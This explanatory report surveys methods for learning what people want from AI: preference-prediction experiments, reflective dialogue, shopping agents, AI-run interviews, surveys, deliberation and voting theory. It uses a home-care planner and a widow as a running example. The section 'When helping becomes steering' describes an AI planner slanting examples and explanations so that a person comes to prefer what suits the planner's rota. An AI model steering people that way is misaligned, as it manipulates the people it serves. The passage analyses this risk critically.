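In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an AI agent did slightly better with a subject's past choices (74%) than with written instructions (71%). An agent that knew nothing about the subject still scored 65%, partly because some lotteries were clearly better than their alternatives.

About half of the subjects (46%) did better through their choices, 28% did better through their instructions, and 27% did equally well with both. The test had only 13 lotteries, so each one was worth nearly eight points. For many subjects the difference may be only one or two lotteries, and some of this split is probably due to chance.

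Part of it was systematic, however. Some questions tested for reversals that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. A person might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this switch, because the second pair of lotteries only divides both chances by four. For subjects who showed no reversals, the two methods worked about equally well. Each reversal, out of a possible four, went with a drop of 4.1 points in the accuracy of the instructions but only 2.6 points in that of the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that subjects who show reversals weigh more considerations at once, which they can do when choosing without having to spell them out.

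Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the instructions that almost closed the gap. It described each subject's preferences after seeing the subject's 13 choices and the same guidance on writing a prompt. An agent using these descriptions predicted 73% of the new choices. The descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own, and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often. Subjects wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning. Accuracy also depended on which AI wrote the descriptions. GPT-5.4 predicted 71% of the choices using its own descriptions and 74% using Claude's.

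Claude still needed to see a subject's choices to write anything useful about that person. A planner could adapt the method by giving the widow a few choices, drafting a description of what she seems to want, and letting her correct it, a step the experiment did not include.

### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

A system can predict a person's fourteenth choice from the first thirteen without learning the reasons for any of them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that collects both judgements and reasons, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). It learns a separate standard for each person, because a single model trained on everyone's judgements can suppress minority views.

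The person first names a value, such as respect. IRDA sorts a large set of examples of an agent's behaviour into groups of similar ones and shows the person the most typical example from each group. The person says whether each is respectful, and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is basing these judgements on and suggests others they might consider. The person replies to these suggestions, and can judge the examples again if they have changed their mind.

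Next, the system looks for the example it is least sure about. The language model reads the whole conversation and estimates how likely the person is to call each remaining example respectful or disrespectful:

uncertainty = 1 − |*p*(respectful) − *p*(disrespectful)|.

Uncertainty is 1 when the model considers the two labels equally likely and 0.1 when it is 95% sure of one. The person judges the most uncertain example, and their explanation is added to the conversation. The language model then acts as a personal reward function. It uses the conversation to label any new behaviour as respectful or disrespectful by that person's standard, and a developer could use those labels to train an agent.

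Blair and colleagues ran two studies, both with GPT-3.5. In the first, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for an agent that picks apples in orchards with different owners. In the second, nine people decided whom an autonomous car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers compared IRDA with a version that asked people to judge and explain examples but left out the reflective dialogue. IRDA predicted participants' later judgements with 68% accuracy in the first study, compared with 59% without the dialogue. In the second, it reached 65%, compared with 53%. The second gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points.

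The first study also supports learning a separate standard for each person. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's judgements did no better than chance, at 48%, while networks trained on 30 judgements from one person averaged 59%.

People agreed more about the car, where networks trained on one person's 30 judgements reached 79% and a pooled network reached 77%, both well above IRDA. These networks received each accident as a ready-made list of 26 numbers, which made their task easier. IRDA needed only six examples per person, but its dialogue took an average of 18 minutes. Participants judged 50 accidents in 12 minutes, so 30 would have taken about seven minutes. When a developer can describe the cases with a short list of features, a series of choices may be a better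 use of people's time than a conversation about their reasons.

### Preferences that form during the questions

Several participants in the apple study began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying out of other people's orchards, and refined it when an example conflicted with it. Blair and colleagues had expected this, citing the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic for the claim that people in unfamiliar situations often construct their preferences instead of reporting ones they already had. Fischhoff's 1991 article on the subject is called "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" On this view, the widow has general concerns about privacy and falling, but no existing preference between a pendant alarm and a motion sensor in the hall. She forms one when someone asks, using what she knows and whatever the question brings to mind.

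Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, conclude that agents should help people construct preferences as well as ask about them. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

- People can state a preference about a *search feature* as soon as someone asks. The widow knows what time she likes to get up.
- They need examples to form a preference about an *experience feature*. She may have to meet two carers before she knows which of them she would rather have help her wash.
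- They need an explanation to form a preference about a *credence feature*. She cannot say whether she wants the sensor until someone tells her what it records and who will see it.

The researchers checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, but which features varied from person to person. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference, so the study shows that people could give an answer after getting help, but not that they would give the same answer a month later. Most participants were young, and the researchers had recruited them by word of mouth.

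To test agents, the researchers built a benchmark called CoShop, in which an agent helps a simulated shopper find clothes, a film or a book. Each shopper is modelled on a real customer and has a target, an item that the customer bought or rated highly. At first the shopper is aware of only a few of her preferences. A question can add a search feature to them, but other features require an example or an explanation. After at most five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

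Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to the shopper. The best result in any domain was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but they hardly ever explained anything, and their descriptions of the examples left out many features. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

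CoShop's rules assume the theory behind it. An agent that only asks questions will do badly because the simulated shopper cannot answer most of them. The scores are good evidence that agents rarely explain things, but the sweater study is better evidence that real people need explanations.

In one transcript, from a run that allowed ten turns, a simulated shopper asked for a simple A-line dress without a hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asked her 20 questions, its full allowance, before it looked at the catalogue. She could say that she wanted something black and casual, but she answered many of the other questions by saying she wasn't sure. She had no budget in mind, for example. GPT-5.2 also asked her several times to confirm that she wanted no pockets. When it then showed her six dresses with detailed descriptions, she discovered that she wanted a gathered waist, no stretch and a price of at most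 $40. Its next search found the target dress. This dress had a frilled collar, and one of the 20 questions had been whether to rule out ruffles altogether.

### When helping becomes steering

An agent that chooses the examples and writes the explanations has some control over the preference a person forms. Suppose the town is short of carers in the mornings. The planner could describe afternoon visits warmly and at length, then show the widow three good afternoon arrangements and one poor morning one. She might come to sincerely prefer afternoons because the planner had steered her towards them to suit the rota.

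There is some evidence that suggestions have this effect. In interviews after the apple study, five of the 21 participants said that features IRDA suggested had made them rethink what they meant by respect. This also makes IRDA's accuracy figures harder to interpret, because participants judged the test scenarios after the dialogue. If a suggestion changed someone's idea of respect, a model given the conversation would predict their judgements better, even though the idea had come from the system. CoShop cannot detect steering because its shoppers have a fixed target. If the target is cotton, any explanation that covers cotton, however slanted, leads the shopper to prefer it.

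Defenders of this approach can reply that nobody can draw out an unformed preference without influencing it. If the planner asks the widow about a motion sensor without explaining it, she will answer based on what the word "sensor" suggests to her, perhaps a camera. Knowledge also helps people resist a bad recommendation. In CoShop, shoppers who knew all their preferences and saw complete descriptions picked the target from the agent's five recommendations more often than the agent ranked it first.

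Li and colleagues also found no sign that GATE's questions had shifted people's views. For each test case, about the same share of people said yes whether they had answered GATE's questions or only written a prompt. But these were different groups of people, so the comparison would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out. The researchers warn that people may give too much weight to a model's predictions.

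The reply is a good argument for explaining the options, but not for slanting the explanation. In the sweater study, the system asked each question first and offered help only to people who wanted it, so anyone with a settled view could state it before the system could affect it. The planner could also tell the widow which arrangement suits the rota best, so that she can allow for this when she listens to its explanation. Neither measure would stop a developer from deliberately steering people.

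### When choices and reasons conflict

Even if the planner asks carefully, the widow's choices may conflict with the reasons she gives. Ellis and Huang found that a subject's past choices and written instructions led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When given both, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions rather than the past choices 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A planner that settles such conflicts without asking may therefore treat the widow differently depending on which model it uses.

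In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) propose giving a person's reasons priority over their choices when the two conflict, and asking the person about the conflict. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If the widow's values influenced her choice, they should appear in her explanation of it.

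Suppose she gives 70 of 100 points to a morning visit and 30 to a pendant alarm. The planner assumes the visit provides safety and company, and the alarm provides safety and independence. It scores each value by adding up the points she gave to the services that provide it. Then she explains that she chose the visit because, if someone helps her dress, she can be out on her own by ten.

| Value | Score from her choices | Score after her explanation |
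|---|---|---|
| Safety | 100 | 30 |
| Company | 70 | 0 |
| Independence | 30 | 30 |

Her choices put safety first and independence last, yet independence is the only value she mentioned. The method therefore treats the planner as wrong about what the visit means to her, and stops counting her 70 points towards safety and company. This leaves safety and independence tied at 30, and the method breaks the tie in favour of independence because she mentioned it.

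This corrects the ranking, but the method only removes values from a service and never adds them. The 70 points she gave to the visit now count towards no value, although she has just said what the visit is for. The method also relies heavily on what she leaves out. She may have left out safety because she thought it was obvious.

Liscio and colleagues tested five methods of estimating what a person values, using a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants had divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 had explained at least one choice. Two evaluators read some participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a combination of methods that prioritized explanations over choices matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as a method that used only choices.

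That comparison overstates how much the reasons help, because the choice-only method assumed that all six policies served cost-effectiveness and so ranked that value first, or joint first, for everyone. The two evaluators agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants what they had meant. Counting the values in people's explanations and ignoring their choices did almost as well as combining the two.

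Choices were the better guide in the lottery experiment but not in the Dutch study, because each experiment measured success in a way that favoured one kind of evidence. Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent could predict further choices, and past choices are good evidence for that. The evaluators in the Dutch study were trying to work out what people cared about, which people often stated directly in their written explanations. The widow's log may therefore be enough to predict her next cancellation, but not to design a new arrangement for her.

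Liscio and colleagues also propose that the system ask people about conflicts between their choices and their reasons. A conflict can arise because the system misread the person's explanation or because the person is inconsistent, so the system would first check that it understood the explanation. If it had understood, it should point out the inconsistency and let the person change the choice or add a reason. Since it cannot question everyone, it would start with the people whose choices and reasons differ most.

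The researchers tested only this order of questioning, by revealing stored labels from the finished survey as if participants had just given them. The order did no better than picking people at random. One problem was that it tended to pick people who had written very little, and whose reasons differed from their choices mainly because they had given so few reasons. Nobody has yet shown with this method that asking real participants about a conflict between their reasons and choices resolves it.

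The home-care planner has only the widow to ask. She has said that she would welcome a morning visit, but she has cancelled most of them. The planner could begin by checking what she meant: "You told us you'd like help in the mornings. Have we got that right?" If she says yes, it can mention the cancellations and ask what went wrong on those days. "Do you still want morning visits?" would be a worse question, because she could answer yes without explaining the cancellations. If she replies that the carer comes at seven, before she can get to the door, then she meant what she said and had good reason to cancel, and the planner only has to schedule the visits later.

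## Reaching many people: surveys, AI interviews and deliberation

The planner can arrange the widow's mornings by talking to her, but who should wait when there are too few carers is a question for the whole town. To learn what the town thinks, the council has to ask many people, and some decisions made before anyone answers shape the result.

### Decisions that come before the answers

Suppose the town has 10,000 adults, and 40% of them think the frailest should always come first. The council writes to everyone. People who hold this view feel strongly about it, so 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The council receives 800 replies in favour and 600 against, and concludes that 57% of the town wants the frailest to come first. This error is called self-selection bias, and a larger consultation does not reduce it. With 100,000 adults, the council would receive ten times as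 many replies and reach the same wrong figure. Inviting a random sample prevents bias in who receives the letter, but not in who replies.

Pollsters correct some of this error by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Weighting by age works if the young people who reply think like the young people who don't. In the example, whether people reply depends on the opinion itself, so weighting by age would probably leave most of the error in place.

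Whoever writes the questions also affects the result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,502 registered American voters, conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. Voters in both parties agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. If a question offers only those two alternatives, few people will choose the billionaires. The poll also covered how much voters cared about 13 issues, and AI came last, which a survey about AI alone could not have shown.

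Finally, the council has to decide whether people should learn about the subject and discuss it before they answer. Unprepared answers show what residents think now, while answers given after learning and discussion are closer to what residents might think if they all had time to study the problem. But most residents have not studied it and may not accept the result.

### Interviews by an AI

Researchers can send a questionnaire to thousands of people, but they can't use it to ask what someone meant by an answer. Human interviewers can ask, but interviewing thousands of people is slow and expensive. Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that runs on Claude, to address this problem. Anthropic describes three stages. During planning, researchers set the study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then interviews each participant in that person's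 own language and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. During analysis, the tool looks for themes across the transcripts and picks out quotations, and researchers check and interpret what it finds.

Anthropic (2025) first tested the tool on 1,250 people from crowdwork platforms, all of whom had another main job. They were 125 scientists, 125 creative professionals and 1,000 people from a general mix of occupations. In the general group, 86% said AI saved them time, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using it at work, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. Almost all participants were satisfied with the interview, which lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

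In the interviews, 65% of participants said AI mainly helped them do tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but only 47% of tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude use fitted that description. The two figures come from different people and count different things, so they don't prove that participants misdescribed their work, although Anthropic lists this as a possible explanation for the difference.

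In December 2025, Anthropic opened the interview to Claude users for a week. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked them what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that would go against this vision or their values. The follow-up questions often uncovered a different wish from the one people gave first. For example, someone might start by talking about automating email, then say they wanted more time with their family when Claude asked what that would make possible.

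Claude then classified the transcripts. It assigned each person one main wish and every concern they had raised. The table shows the five most common of each.

| What people most wanted from AI | Share | What worried them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| To grow or feel better as a person | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
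| To manage daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| To have more free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| To become financially independent | 9.7% | Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |

The person who moved from email to family time counts once, under the wish Claude judged to be the main one. The ranking therefore depends on many judgements like this, especially where the shares are close. When asked about progress, 81% said AI had already taken a step towards their wish. Claude rated 67% of participants as positive about AI overall, and at least 60% in every country.

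### What a sample of users leaves out

These participants were active Claude users, so the study largely missed people who had tried AI and given up, who objected to it, or who had never had access to it. This makes the 81% figure hard to interpret, because people whom AI has never helped are less likely to keep using it. *Before You Cite That Study*, a blog post about how companies use research, points out that Anthropic talked to Claude users because it had access to them. The long list of countries can also mislead, because nearly half of the participants came from North America and Western Europe, and only about 2,000 from Sub-Saharan Africa.

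The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* criticizes Anthropic's study for asking about positive visions first and for using the company's own product as the interviewer. Anthropic accepts that the order of the questions may have led people to dwell on the positive.

One participant published part of their transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. In it, Claude asked what the person would choose if AI could help with anything "in your life". That wording encourages personal answers, which may be one reason only 9.4% of participants mainly wanted AI to solve problems for society, such as disease or poverty. Claude also asked the participant not to share private information such as health details. That instruction protects privacy, but it would make an interview a poor way to learn about circumstances such as the widow's stairs.

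One of Anthropic's main findings in the study was that hope and fear about the same thing often occurred in the same person. For example, people who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The interview may have contributed to this overlap by asking people what could spoil their own wish. Anthropic replies that if the interview's structure were the cause, the overlap would be about the same for every topic, whereas it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. This is a good reason to think the wording doesn't explain all of the overlap, but it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

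### A survey of the general public

The Anthropic Public Record is a survey series that includes people who do not use AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the series in November and December 2025. YouGov drew them from its online panel, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity within each state, and weighted the answers to match census figures. Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June 2026.

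Anthropic gives a national margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. This is wider than the margin of about ±0.4 for a simple random sample of that size, because the survey deliberately included extra people from small states and then gave their answers less weight. The margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for the possibility that people who join an online survey panel think differently about AI from people of the same age and education who don't.

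Only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. An AI company paid for the survey and had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more believable. 71% of respondents wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. Many Americans therefore seem to want the government to act as a check on the companies, even though they don't trust it much either.

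The survey can compare users with non-users, but the interviews covered only users. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. But when Anthropic analysed the economic answers in the Claude interviews, the people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing their jobs. Both findings can be true, because the second compares users only with each other. Someone who saw only the interviews might wrongly conclude that worry rises with use across the whole population.

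A sample of AI users would have given nearly the right answer on some questions, but researchers had to survey other people too to know which ones. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted AI companies more than other people did and worried less about every harm in the survey, but 74% of them wanted government involvement, close to the national figure.

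The form of the questions also makes a large difference. In the survey, 64% of people worried about job losses, compared with 22% who raised jobs or the economy in the Claude interviews. Some of the gap comes from who took part, but survey respondents saw a list of 20 harms and could flag as many as they liked, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". A list reminds people of things they might not have mentioned in response to an open question, which draws out what comes to mind first. The 64% also cannot be compared directly with the 48% who hoped AI would cure diseases, because people could choose only three hopes.

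### What people ask for in their own words

The PRISM dataset records what 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries want from language models. It includes samples from Britain and the United States that match census figures. Participants wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how it should always behave, and also held conversations with models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reanalysed the written instructions.

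Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. These figures show what people thought of first, so the other 51% may also have cared about the truth. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular. A model that always followed expert consensus would satisfy the first group but might annoy the people who wanted unpopular facts.

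People disagreed openly about other things. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. People also disagreed about safety restrictions, which some considered protection and others censorship. Many instructions had conditions, such as that the AI should never sound human unless a user asks it to. Developers usually train language models by asking people which of two replies they prefer, which gives those people no way to state such a condition.

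People in different countries can also use the same word to mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite earlier research in which people broadly agreed that AI for education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to refer to the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

Turning such answers into percentages requires judgement. Two people who independently sorted a tenth of the answers had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them agreed slightly more with a language model, at 0.55, but the model tended to find more values in each answer, so its totals were higher. When the researchers let a model invent its own categories, the categories became vague or repetitive as the number of answers grew. Claude's classifications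 of 80,508 interviews probably involve similar judgements, so small differences between its categories may mean little.

### Asking again

Opinions about AI may change as people use it more or read about an accident. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs a repeated survey called Global Dialogues, with roughly 1,000 people across dozens of countries in each round. Participants have repeatedly reported more trust in AI chatbots than in the companies that build them, so this is less likely to be a passing reaction to the news. The result also suggests caution in interpreting the 15% in the Anthropic Public Record, since people who distrust AI companies may still rely on what those companies' chatbots tell them.

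Repeated surveys can also seem to show a change in opinion when there hasn't been one. With 1,000 people in a round, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ±3 points. If two rounds use separate random samples, the margin for the difference between them is about ±4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% could easily be chance. A change in who answers could look like a change of opinion too. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record, and its larger samples will make much smaller changes detectable.

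### Briefing people before asking

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in 1988 to find out what people would think if they knew more about a subject. A random sample first answers a questionnaire. Participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with moderators, and question experts who disagree with each other. At the end they answer the same questionnaire. Organisers may also give the questionnaire, both times, to a comparison group that does not take part in the discussions.

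Suppose 60% of both the participants and the comparison group in the town initially support always putting the frailest first. Support then falls to 48% among participants and 57% in the comparison group. The exercise accounts for about nine points of the participants' twelve-point drop. The other three could come from news during those weeks or from answering the questionnaire twice.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an exercise of this kind on generative AI in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries accepted humanlike chatbots, provided that users were told they were talking to an AI. A yes-or-no question would have missed this condition, which might also satisfy some people on both sides of the disagreement in PRISM.

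Briefing people can influence them, much as the planner's explanations could steer the widow. A shift in opinion shows that the exercise had an effect, but not that the new opinions are better. Whether they are better depends partly on whether the briefing material was fair, so organisers often have people from opposing sides check it.

### The trial in Camden

The London borough of Camden consulted its residents about adult social care in four online phases between September 2025 and March 2026 (Camden Council, *Who Cares?*, 2026). The think tank Demos designed the consultation with the council and other partners to test whether technology could make it affordable to include many more people in deliberation.

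More than 1,200 residents first wrote down what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. Nearly 800 of them said they were interested in doing more, and the organisers drew a representative panel of 50 from this group by lot. Of these, 41 took part in three sessions with experts. The council then showed the wider public a summary and received 564 responses. Finally, 30 panel members returned for three more sessions and agreed on what they expected from individuals, communities, care workers, the council and the government.

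The lottery could balance the panel by characteristics such as age and ethnicity, but only among people who had volunteered. In the first phase, 67% of participants were women and 29% were men. Still, 59% had never taken part in a council decision before, and 64% had never received care or support, so the consultation reached beyond the people who usually respond.

Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that the panel's top priority was choice and control over one's own care, followed by affordable care with fair funding. Many panel members described needing care as a loss of autonomy, much as the widow does. The panel also ranked 71 ideas for action, but the council treats that ranking as only an early step. Each person had time to discuss only some of the ideas, and nobody had first checked which ones were feasible or already under way.

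The final expectations received 83% to 97% support, well above the 73% threshold the panel had chosen for consensus. Many, such as high-quality care and fair pay for care workers, are things few people would oppose. The home-care planner could not use them to decide whose visit to postpone. The panel did discuss trade-offs over funding, but a planner would need it to vote on specific ones, such as whether to shorten everyone's visits or make some people wait.

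In a survey at the end, 83% of the panel said their perspective on their own role in social care had changed a lot. This is weaker evidence than a deliberative poll provides, because people judged their own change and those who had dropped out did not answer.

Technology helped less than the organisers had hoped. They tried an audio platform meant to run small-group discussions without human facilitators by prompting people who had not spoken. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a facilitator writes that participants got better at running their own discussions. Between 83% and 93% felt they had opportunities to share their views, but there were many silences, and quieter people sometimes hardly spoke. Several participants would have preferred to see each other. Demos is unsure whether such groups can do without a facilitator. The council concluded that the platform did not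 suit its purpose and used Zoom for the final sessions. There was also an AI tool that answered questions from a set of trusted documents, but hardly anyone used it.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the main methods. The entries on cost are rough judgements, except for Camden's budget.

| Method | Depth | Whom the answers represent | Time to collect answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
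| AI interviews with Claude users | 10 to 15 minutes, with follow-up questions | Claude users who chose to take part | One week | Low for each extra person |
| Anthropic Public Record | Fixed questions, without follow-up | Americans aged 16 and over, as far as an online panel can | Six weeks | High in total because of the large sample |
| PRISM's written instructions | A few sentences in people's own words | English-speaking crowdworkers, mostly outside a representative sample in any one country | A typical survey took 13 minutes per person | Moderate, because people have to interpret the answers |
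| Global Dialogues | Repeated questions that can show change | About 1,000 people from many countries in each round | Each round is quick, but trends take months or years | Moderate, and it recurs |
| Deliberative polling | Hours of briefing and discussion | A random sample, if enough of those invited take part | Often a weekend, after months of preparation | High for each person |
| Camden's four phases | About 11 minutes for most people and several sessions for the panel | Residents who volunteered, and a balanced panel drawn from them | Nearly six months | £31,500, excluding staff and evaluation |

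The town could use several of these methods for different parts of its problem. Interviews could reveal options that the council had not considered, such as asking neighbours to cover some visits. A survey of a random sample could then show how many people support each option, and a panel could work through the hardest trade-offs. But the town is short of carers this winter, and a process as long as Camden's would not finish until spring. The town would do better to survey a random sample now to help set a temporary rule, and start recruiting a panel to decide what should happen next winter.

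## Combining answers that conflict

Suppose the town surveys a random sample and finds that 60% of residents want the frailest people to get care first, while 40% want shorter visits for everyone so that nobody has to wait. If the council follows the majority and the same 60% win every question like this one, the other 40% will keep answering surveys without ever changing a result. Averaging can produce a result that nobody wants, such as sending a carer at ten when half the residents of a street want her at eight and the other half want her at noon.

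Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face this problem at many stages, including when they decide whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on, and what to do when annotators label the same example differently. Developers usually combine people's preferences on these matters implicitly, if at all.

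### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking even when every voter's own ranking is consistent. Suppose the council offers three rules for the winter: the frailest first, the longest-waiting first, or people who live alone first. A third of residents rank the rules in that order. Another third prefer longest-waiting, then living alone, then frailest, and the rest prefer living alone, then frailest, then longest-waiting. Two-thirds of residents then prefer "frailest" to "longest-waiting", two-thirds prefer "longest-waiting" to "living alone", and two-thirds prefer "living alone" to "frailest". Whichever rule the council picks, two-thirds of residents would prefer the same alternative.

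In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered any method that takes people's rankings of three or more options and produces one collective ranking, and he made four demands of it:

- It gives a consistent ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, so a third option makes no difference to it.
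- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all four.

Many voting rules do not meet the third demand. With three options, the Borda count gives each option two points for every first place and one for every second place. Suppose 60 of 100 residents rank the rules frailest, longest-waiting, living alone, and 40 rank them longest-waiting, living alone, frailest. "Longest-waiting" wins with 140 points, against 120 for "frailest" and 40 for "living alone". If the council withdraws "living alone" and gives one point for each first place, "frailest" wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind.

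The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally bad, or that they often break a demand in practice. With only two options, majority voting meets all the demands. If the options lie on a line, such as visits of 20, 30 or 40 minutes, and everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, majority preferences don't form a cycle. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings. If residents could say how much each rule would help or harm them, the council could add up the amounts, but it would have to assume that the widow's "8 out of 10" means the same as her neighbour's. Whoever designs a method therefore has to decide which demand to relax or what extra information to collect.

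### Agreement across groups

Polis is an online platform for finding agreement between people who usually disagree. Participants write short statements about a question and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements by others. As Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) note in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Taiwan and Australia have used Polis in making national policy.

The software sorts people into groups by how they voted, so nobody has to declare which side they are on. It then scores each statement by how likely a member of each group is to agree with it, and multiplies these figures together:

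group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2).

The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting too much. If only two members of a group have voted on a statement and both agreed, the group counts as 75% in favour, not 100%. In large groups the adjustment changes the result very little, and the table leaves it out.

| Statement | Support in group 1 (60% of people) | Support in group 2 (40% of people) | Overall support | Product |
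|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The frailest should always come first." | 100% | 20% | 68% | 0.20 |
| B: "Shorten the longest visits before cancelling any." | 65% | 70% | 67% | 0.455 |

A majority vote based on the totals would pick A by one percentage point. Polis would rank B far above A because most people in both groups can accept B.

The product does not account for the size of the groups. If group 2 contained only 5% of the people, A would have 96% support overall and B about 65%, but B would still have the higher product. This protects small groups, but it also lets one of them block a statement that nearly everyone supports. The product also does not protect people whom the software has not placed in a group of their own. A third of the town does not support B. If most of them are people with long visits, spread across both groups, the product does not show that B would mainly burden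 them.

Scoring by agreement can also reward vagueness. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point to statements that ranked highly in Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used Polis to collect principles for a language model. One was that the AI should always do the right thing. People who disagree about what is right can all vote for that, so a developer learns nothing from it about how the model should behave.

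### Ranking values by wisdom

Klingefjord and colleagues designed Moral Graph Elicitation to collect something more specific. Each participant picks a difficult request to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a son who won't do his homework. A GPT-4 interviewer then asks the participant what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a slogan, the interviewer asks about their own past choices and what they paid attention to when making them.

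The result is a "values card", a short list of things to attend to that the person sees as part of living well and not just as a means to an end. In home care, a card for "independence" might list chances for the resident to do things for herself and signs that help is embarrassing her. A carer could act on this list more easily than on the word "independence" alone.

GPT-4 then writes a story about someone who used to act on one value in a certain context and now acts on another, and participants judge whether that person has become wiser. The researchers count a change as a gain in wisdom if the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters. If a majority see a gain, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together make up the moral graph.

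The system finds the leading values using PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

They tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation. It typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented. The same share thought their value's position was fair when they saw it beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise.

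Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As more people gave judgements, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand. But this is one value in one scenario, and they assume that people with experience of a decision are wiser about it.

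Critics can object to ranking values by judged wisdom. Every arrow needs a majority, so a majority's idea of wisdom can override a minority's, much as in an ordinary vote. A participant who believes a religious leader should guide the girl may see a move towards autonomy as a loss. The stories make this worse, because GPT-4 writes them to make the change look like a plausible gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could sway participants. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would help reveal how much of the agreement comes from the storytelling.

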